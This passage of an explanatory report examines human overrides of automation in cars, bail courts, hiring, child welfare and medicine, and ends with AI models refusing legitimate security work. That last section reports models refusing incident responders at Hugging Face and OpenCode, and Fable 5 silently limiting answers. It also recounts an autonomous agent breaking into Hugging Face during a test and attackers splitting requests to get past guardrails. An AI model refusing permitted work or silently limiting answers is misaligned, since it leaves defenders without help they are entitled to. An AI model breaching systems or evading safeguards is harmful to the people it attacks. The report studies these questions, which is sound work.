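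The monitor also raised many false alarms, in the sense that it warned drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Of the warnings that ended at the silent stage and had film of the driver's hands, 52% came when at least one hand was already on the wheel. So did eight of the nine lockouts with usable film. These drivers were touching the wheel without turning it, and some may have been watching the road carefully. Other drivers silenced warnings with a knee.

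Mueller and colleagues think the warnings and lockouts did some good, because long lapses became rarer. That seems likely for the lapses, but the evidence on lockouts is weak, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 and there was no comparison group whose cars lacked lockouts. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, which suggests that either they had not understood the message or slowing the car did not deter them. The study did not measure crash risk, so it also can't show whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones.

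Drivers seem willing to accept lockouts. Fleet Management Weekly's *Many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* (2022) reports that in an IIHS survey, a slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise (General Motors' system) owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once someone had explained their purpose.

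### The Autopilot recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. According to Kahn and colleagues, NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes and many more that caused serious injuries. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

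In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and carried out the recall through a software update. The update made the visual warnings more prominent, made the steering feature simpler to turn on and off, and added checks when drivers turned it on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

The suspension is probably the most useful of these changes. The cars in the IIHS study ran software from 2021 and 2022, and their drivers adapted to the warnings within weeks, so drivers might adapt to larger warnings too. A suspension that depends on repeated lapses is harder to avoid by timing each response. Mueller and colleagues similarly suggested that systems account for how often a driver had needed warnings and how far those warnings had escalated.

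Tesla required no training with the update. The update came with a written summary that drivers could skip, and drivers could ignore some of the update's safety features. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into the steering feature and the update. Kahn and colleagues wrote that November that it was still unclear whether the changes had worked.

### Spending the safety gain

Drivers who look at their phones because the car is steering may be showing risk compensation, in which people offset a gain in safety by driving faster or paying less attention. The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Its taxis with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, had about the same accident rate as otherwise identical taxis without them. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply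 and kept to their lanes less well.

The study suggests that drivers can cancel out the whole safety gain by taking more risks, but it covered one fleet of professional drivers who knew which brakes they had. Similar accident rates could also mean that the brakes did not help prevent the kinds of accident taxis have most often.

Other safety features have kept at least part of their benefit. Mueller and colleagues cite crash studies in which automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevented the kinds of crash they were meant to prevent. In the British speed trials, drivers did not make up for lost time by going faster when below the limit, and observers who rode with them saw less bad driving while the limiter was on. People may drive better with an observer in the car, but the speed records do not depend on observers. One sign of compensation did appear in the simulator,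 where drivers with either type of limiter followed the car ahead more closely just before overtaking.

The results for partial automation look more like those for the taxis. A second IIHS and MIT study, of Volvo's Pilot Assist, found drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the system than while driving unaided. Some became more distracted over the month, and IIHS reports that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. In an earlier survey, drivers said such activities were safer with the automation on.

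One possible explanation for these results is that people compensate for help they can feel. Emergency braking hardly ever activates, so it gives drivers little reason to change how they drive. They have more reason to change when a car steers for an hour without trouble, because they can feel it helping the whole time.

### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that designers should not build partly automated systems. They would keep the person in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then switch to it in one step, which they call the cliff edge. They make exceptions for small sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

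The argument starts from the automation conundrum, in which better automation leaves people less ready to take over. An example with invented numbers shows when this makes partial automation worse than none. Suppose that a driver without automation makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles, and that the automation prevents all 10 but sometimes fails itself.

| | Automation failures per 100,000 miles | Share the driver misses | Dangerous errors left |
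| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | 0 | – | 10 |
| Basic system, attentive driver | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Basic system, distracted driver | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Better system, very distracted driver | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Excellent system, driver asleep | 5 | 100% | 5 |

The danger Young and Stanton describe appears in the third and fourth rows, where the automation makes driving worse. But the last row shows that an imperfect machine can be safer than a person even if nobody is watching, as long as it fails less often than a person makes mistakes. The first system also helps if monitors and lockouts keep the driver attentive. Crash data are needed to tell whether real cars fall in the second row or the third, and Mueller and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether partial automation has a net safety benefit.

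Young and Stanton acknowledge a related objection, that waiting for automated vehicles to be perfect would lead to avoidable deaths. Some models suggest that vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that designers can use the same sensors to inform drivers instead of replacing them. Adaptive cruise control, for example, already measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, so a car could display them or warn the driver while leaving the pedals alone. This would prevent some rear-end collisions in the meantime, but it doesn't justify delaying a vehicle that already drives better than people do.

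They also claim that anything between human and machine control only causes problems, which is too sweeping. A speed limiter that drivers can override shares control of the accelerator, and in the British trials it reduced speeding without clearly harming the rest of their driving. Halfway systems also differ from one another. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to a system that switches off when they steer were less willing to take the wheel in a difficult situation than drivers used to sharing the steering.

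The speed forecasts also cast some doubt on whether information can substitute for control, because the advisory form, which only informs the driver, did far worse than the other two. But speeding may be an unfair test, since many people who break the limit know they are doing it. A display might help more with judging how fast a gap is closing, which is hard even for a driver who is trying.

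## Judges, managers and caseworkers who can overrule an algorithm

Many courts, employers and public agencies use algorithms to predict outcomes for defendants, job applicants and families, but leave the final decision to a person. When a judge rejects an algorithm's advice, she may have information the algorithm lacks, or she may be wrong. Her reason is harder to infer than a driver's reason for overriding a speed limiter, which is usually to speed. These institutions also record the advice, the decision and often the result, so researchers can test whether people's overrides are better than the advice they reject.

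### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing before trial, nobody learns whether she was right, because in jail he can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street. Employers likewise never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out. Detained defendants also differ from released ones, because judges tend to detain the people who worry them most. If judges are any good at spotting risk, counting only released defendants makes the algorithm look safer than it is.

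Judges also differ in how many people they want to release. One who releases half of all defendants will probably see less misconduct than one who releases 90%, even if she is worse at telling them apart. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 85% who have the lowest risk scores. The effect of her discretion is

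(judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate).

A positive number means her overrides made the decisions less accurate. If she agrees with the algorithm's ranking and just prefers a different release rate, the number is zero.

To estimate the algorithm's rate, the researchers had to work out what would happen if everyone in that low-score group were released. They relied on how defendants are matched with judges, which depends largely on who is on shift and is close to random. Judges who work the same shifts therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them.

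| Judge | Share of the low-score group released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 80% | 14% |
| Moderate | 90% | 16% |
| Lenient | 95% | 17% |

Misconduct rises by two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so extending a line through these figures to the point where the judge releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% for the algorithm. If a judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm has a misconduct rate of 20%, her discretion has added two percentage points.

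Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed that the detained defendants would all have behaved well if released, or all badly. Depending on the assumption, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges would have looked worse than the algorithm.

### Bail judges

Angelova and her co-authors applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report that scored the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. A new-arrest score of 6 produced a recommendation to detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

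Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random, which in the expected-loss model from the first section means they rejected good advice about as readily as bad.

The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in political affiliation and years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably who these six are, so it would be hard to limit overrides to this group.

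A judge might look inaccurate because she has aims other than preventing misconduct, such as keeping a parent at home. She would then be departing from her legal task, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when misconduct included only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

A more serious limit is that these judges could learn little for themselves. They generally decided from the written report, before the hearing. Hearings usually took less than five minutes, the judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Judges who questioned defendants and heard proper arguments might make better overrides.

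### Hiring managers and merchants

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked. The data from after testing began cover 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

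The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered to the companies because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent some of that time in paid training. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager passed over an applicant for one with a lower rating. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for applicants' ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, gave no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

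This evidence is weaker than the bail study's, because nobody assigned the applicants at random. The data also don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the study counted that as an exception even though the manager had followed the test. Hoffman and his co-authors tried to limit both problems, and they conclude only that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, not that every exception is bad.

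A company that controls the decision can avoid the missing outcomes by running an experiment. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports one at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a tool trained on past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may have heard about it from customers or suppliers. For an old product, the sales record probably already contains most of what the merchant knows.

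The average therefore obscures a useful distinction between products. The retailer could let merchants override the tool on growing products and make its decisions binding on the rest. This would be easier than identifying which merchants have good judgement.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best-known evidence for discretion comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score was based on each child's predicted chances of being reported again and of later being removed from home by the county. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory. This was a fairly mild hard stop, because workers could still skip the investigation with a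 supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that its database had been wrongly returning zeros for some inputs. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

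The workers did use the score. Before the launch, they chose to investigate 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. But they also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the true score was higher, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for other cases with the same displayed scores. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions were often justified.

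The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated overrated cases noticeably less often only in the highest group. Even when the mandatory label was wrong, they followed it 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all cases with the label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some correct overrides, but the study can't separate that effect from the workers' own caution about leaving a child at risk.

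De-Arteaga and her co-authors mostly judged the decisions against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. They had no measure of what happened to children whose cases the workers declined to investigate. The workers may also not have known that the scores were wrong. They could have acted on something alarming they heard on the phone, which would protect the child just as well but would not have alerted the county to the fault.

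### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The child-welfare study tested whether people can resist a malfunctioning algorithm, while the bail study tested whether they can improve on one that works. Both findings can be right, and an agency has to weigh them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discretion adds two wrong decisions per 100 when the algorithm works and prevents 20 per 100 when it malfunctions. Discretion then reduces wrong decisions overall only if the algorithm malfunctions in more than one case in 11. An agency that checked its inputs every day could keep faults far rarer than that, although some faults are serious enough to justify discretion even when they are much rarer.

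The two groups of workers also had different information. Allegheny's call workers heard the calls and could look up the original records, including correct information that the faulty score had missed. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and her co-authors caution that workers who start after such a tool is in place may not do as well.

Judges' use of information also explains much of the difference in their performance. The better and worse judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Angelova and colleagues then modeled each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that the other things they noticed were useful. The worse judges did worse than their model, so they would have improved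 by applying their usual approach to those facts consistently and ignoring everything else.

The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warning signs that pretrial officers had noted in the report. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they gave demographic factors such as race far more importance than the better judges did, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

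Having information the algorithm lacks is therefore not enough, because the worse judges had such information and it made their decisions less accurate. The information also has to predict the outcome, and the person has to give it roughly the right weight. An employer or agency could check this by asking people to record a reason for each override and comparing outcomes across reasons. As the hospital cases showed, people may type whatever gets them past the screen, but the comparison would still show which reasons never predict the outcome.

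### Following advice that is wrong

People can also fail to override when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a person.

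Advice can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. If a release goes wrong, she may expect more blame if she acted against the recommendation and less if she followed it. On this account, a recommendation works as a soft stop even if the judge can reject it with one click.

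Pressure on judges changes how closely they follow algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Some laboratory research has found that making people accountable reduces automation bias, but these elections seem to have made judges more cautious without making them more accurate.

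*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a more troubling case, in which a tool for immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Their supervisors largely offset that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. The officers and supervisors may have been following what they took to be policy rather than trusting the tool, so this isn't clear evidence of automation bias. But their review did little to counteract a bad change in the software.

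### Narrowing the choice

A designer can let people change an algorithm's answer within limits, which is a middle option between a binding decision and advice they can ignore. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with forecasts from an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a very small amount, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. A tight limit keeps most of the algorithm's accuracy and gives people enough control that they don't reject it altogether. But they can't do much when the algorithm is badly wrong, as Allegheny's score sometimes was.

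Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tried limiting people to a short menu of actions. At each step, an AI system scores every possible action, and the software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. An action a stays on the menu if

q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε.

Here q is the rescaled score, W is a small random boost and ε sets how much freedom the person has. If four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, and ε is 0.1, the person would normally choose between the first two. Every action is available when ε is 1, and the AI system in effect decides alone when ε is 0.

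The random boost makes the results change gradually as ε changes, which makes a good setting easier to find. The researchers' search method divides the range of ε into intervals and tests the midpoint of each. It drops intervals whose midpoints score well below the best, then splits each remaining interval in half and tests again. Because neighbouring settings give similar results, it can rule out a whole interval after testing one point.

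In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. On every turn they chose one burning square to put out, while the fire spread at random from the others. Some players had to choose from a limited menu of squares, with the excluded squares faded. At the best setting, players with the menu scored 29.65% better than players without it and 2.31% better than the AI system alone. The score counted squares lost, so players with the menu lost roughly 30% less forest than those without it.

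Most of that gain came from stopping people from making bad moves, since the AI system was already much better than they were. The 2.31% is more interesting because it suggests that people chose well among the moves the system rated about equally. That figure may be slightly too high, though, since Straitouri and colleagues appear to have picked the best of dozens of settings using the same games that measured its advantage. They also acknowledge that they tested only one toy game.

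The menu's advantage over ordinary advice is that people don't have to judge when to trust the machine. But it is a hard stop on every action it leaves out. In the game, a bad menu lost players a few imaginary trees. If Allegheny had used one, the database fault could have removed "investigate" from the screen for a child in danger, and a call worker who doubted the menu could not have overruled it. A safer version might let people reach the hidden actions with an extra step, which would make the menu a soft stop. Players didn't have that option, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

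### Whether people keep the judgement they need

If relying on an algorithm erodes people's skills, their overrides will become less valuable. A study of colonoscopy gives some early evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

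In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

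| Period | AI in use | Examinations | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

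It would be surprising if doctors this experienced lost a skill within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they came to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it. Such a change would resemble a lapse of attention more than the loss of practised skill that researchers have looked for in pilots, and it might be easier to reverse.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres then did nearly twice as many examinations of the kind studied, and the new patients may have differed in ways the study did not adjust for. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. Science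 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. Randomised trials have found that this kind of software raises detection by about 8 points. If the doctors had only become worse at working without it, they should have found adenomas more often with it than they did unaided before its introduction. They found them slightly less often, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Another, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in the unaided group had already become dependent on it. A trial that randomly assigned doctors, rather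 than examination dates, to work with the software could help decide between these explanations.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the missed growths may have been mainly the less dangerous ones. That is somewhat reassuring for the patients, but it doesn't show that unaided detection would remain good after years of using the software.

### A legal right to overrule

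The EU's AI Act treats the power to override as a safeguard. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and access to public benefits, to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

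These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the caseworker who failed to override it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm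 at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before using it.

The bail study supports his view of people's abilities. The immigration case shows how, when a person approves each decision, a change in software can look like ordinary judgement. The Allegheny workers are a partial counterexample, since they caught many of the errors, but they had independent information and experience that Article 14 does not guarantee. Article 14's warning about automation bias is sensible, though knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

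The evidence Green demands is also practical to collect in some places. A court that already assigns cases roughly at random has most of what it needs to compare its judges' overrides with the algorithm's advice. An agency without random assignment could have a second worker decide a sample of cases without seeing the score, then follow up the cases where the two workers disagreed. Either check could show whether a right to override was improving decisions before a court or agency relied on it as a safeguard, although some outcomes would still be missing.

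## AI models that refuse security staff during an attack

Developers add refusals to AI models to stop intruders, but security analysts often need to know the same things, so a model may refuse both. An analyst can't override a refusal the way a judge can reject an algorithm's advice and decide the case herself. The analyst can reword the request, try another model or ask the developer for special access, but during a break-in there may not be time for any of these.

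### How a model comes to refuse

Most organisations use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and answer requests over the internet. The developer can train a hosted model to decline certain requests, and can also run separate filters that block requests and answers that look dangerous. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described both methods in December 2025.

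Another option is to pass sensitive requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Users do not always know when a developer has limited a model. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 because Fable 5 had silently limited its answers to people suspected of trying to copy Anthropic's technology. A silent limit on security work would be worse than a refusal, because the analyst would not know to look elsewhere.

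Removing one of these constraints may make little difference if another remains. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off. A version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less completed 95.0%, so nearly all of the general-purpose model's refusals of these requests came from its training.

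### Why the wording may not be enough

Suppose someone pastes a hidden program into a chat and asks how it survives a restart. A defender needs the answer to remove the program, and an attacker could use the same answer to build a better one. If both type the same words, a filter that relies only on wording must either allow both requests or block both. Improving the filter can help only when the requests are worded differently.

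The model lacks information about who is asking and whether they are responsible for the computers involved. A user can state this, but an attacker can make the same claim, so evidence that is hard to fake, such as a verified identity or an employer's confirmation, is more useful.

### Hugging Face's responders

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the response. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, and its responders needed to reconstruct their order, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

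The security staff began with commercial hosted models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' guardrails blocked it. Hugging Face wrote that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without going through the developer's filters. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

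The disclosure named no provider, and Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run themselves. A fuller report on 27 July named the models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also names both models.

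The refusals caused a delay and a change of tools. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not say how long the delay lasted or attribute any extra damage to it. Forlini dates the attack to 9–13 July, and Hugging Face detected it in the week that began on the 13th, so much of the log analysis probably happened after the intruder had stopped. Speed still mattered, because stolen credentials are dangerous until someone cancels them. But the company said that AI analysis had let it do in hours what would usually take days, so it kept that speed despite changing tools.

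At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model the intruder was using. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack had come from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, during a test of their hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products, so the attacker had fewer constraints than the people investigating it.

### OpenCode

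A similar refusal happened that October. OpenCode makes a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, and one of its services stores customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that an intruder breached that service on 16 October, affecting 1.4% of its users.

*해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a summary of an Axios report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, describes the response to an attack. OpenCode's co-creator Dax Raad said the attack lasted 48 hours and the company had to run its own AI agents around the clock. The models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse when it reached code that might be malicious.

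A refusal halfway through the work can be more disruptive than one at the start, because the team has already planned around the model. OpenCode later obtained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions. As with Hugging Face, the reports show that refusals interrupted the work, but not that they made the breach worse.

### Refusals in a student competition

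Two incidents can't show how common such refusals are. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI counted refusals across 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

| Type of prompt | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| All prompts | 12.2% |
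| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |

The study's finding of no refusals for log analysis does not contradict Hugging Face's experience, because the study sorted prompts by keyword and checked for log analysis last. Log questions that mentioned malware or a breach went into other categories, so only the mildest were counted as log analysis. Hugging Face, by contrast, was submitting thousands of real attack commands.

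Attack vocabulary doesn't fully explain the refusals. The models refused system hardening requests at the highest rate, although this work usually involves little talk of attacks. Attack terms and statements of authorisation predicted refusals hardly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them much better. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refused prompts because they resembled harmful ones in meaning, rather than because they contained particular words.

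The most surprising result is that telling a model the work was authorised made a refusal more likely. The reason may be that students who mentioned authorisation were asking for riskier things. To test this, the researchers removed the mention from the prompts, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports the view that mentioning authorisation itself increases refusals, though the rewriting sometimes changed other words too. The overall rates imply that only about 140 prompts mentioned authorisation. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both authorisation and attack terms, seems to come from about ten prompts.

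Such a response could even be reasonable. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 people asking about an attack tool are attackers. Half of the attackers claim to be authorised, but only 6% of the defenders do, roughly the share in the competition. About 8% of the people who make the claim are then attackers, compared with 1% of the whole group. Making the claim therefore raises the probability that someone is an attacker, even though most people who make it are honest.

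The study is also limited to three models from 2024, whose refusal rates differed widely: 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. Newer models may refuse more or less often. The researchers also counted deflections and vague answers as refusals, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals.

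The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "could be misused for", so a useful answer that ended with a warning could count as a refusal. When three of them labelled 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with 50% for the phrase search. The researchers therefore treat their published refusal rates as upper bounds.

That may not be right for the overall rate. The search flagged half of the 200 responses but only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 must have included a far higher share of refusals. The published agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals and that about five of the 100 unflagged ones were. If those error rates held across the full set, the mistakes would nearly cancel out and the true rate would still be about 12%. But five missed refusals are too few for a firm estimate.

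The study also does not measure harm. Each conversation was a single request and reply, so the data do not show how often a student got help by asking again. The researchers planned to compare teams' refusal rates with their competition scores but report no result.

### Figures for newer models

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Its 1.5% completion rate comes from test requests for advanced attack techniques, which it restricts on purpose, so the rate doesn't measure how often legitimate work is blocked.

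The AINews newsletter *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* relays Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 hands over to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so it reveals little about how often this happens to security staff. If security work made up 2% of sessions, Fable 5 could hand over every one of them and the average could still be below 5%.

To measure a useful false-refusal rate, a developer would need a set of requests known to be legitimate, as in the competition, including requests that contain long logs and malicious code. The developer could publish this rate beside the share of harmful requests that the same safeguards stop, since either figure alone is easy to improve by making the other worse.

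### The developers' case

Developers have good reason to distrust people who say they are defenders. CNA reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its tools against several technology firms and government agencies, and that people did as little as 10% to 20% of the work. According to an analyst quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), the group seems to have split its work into small, harmless-looking requests. Capable attackers evidently want to use hosted models, though in this case the guardrails failed to stop them.

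A single successful attack may also harm thousands of people, while a refused analyst may lose only a few minutes. That difference could justify even a filter that mostly blocks legitimate requests, like the one in the first section's example. But a false block can do serious harm in an emergency, as happened when hospital hard stops delayed treatment. A developer that assumes every refusal causes a delay of only a few minutes will set its filters too strictly for incident response.

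The attack on Hugging Face is also some evidence in favor of guardrails, because the models that carried it out were running without the usual ones. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company was assessing its own product, but the claim is believable because those guardrails are designed to detect this kind of activity.

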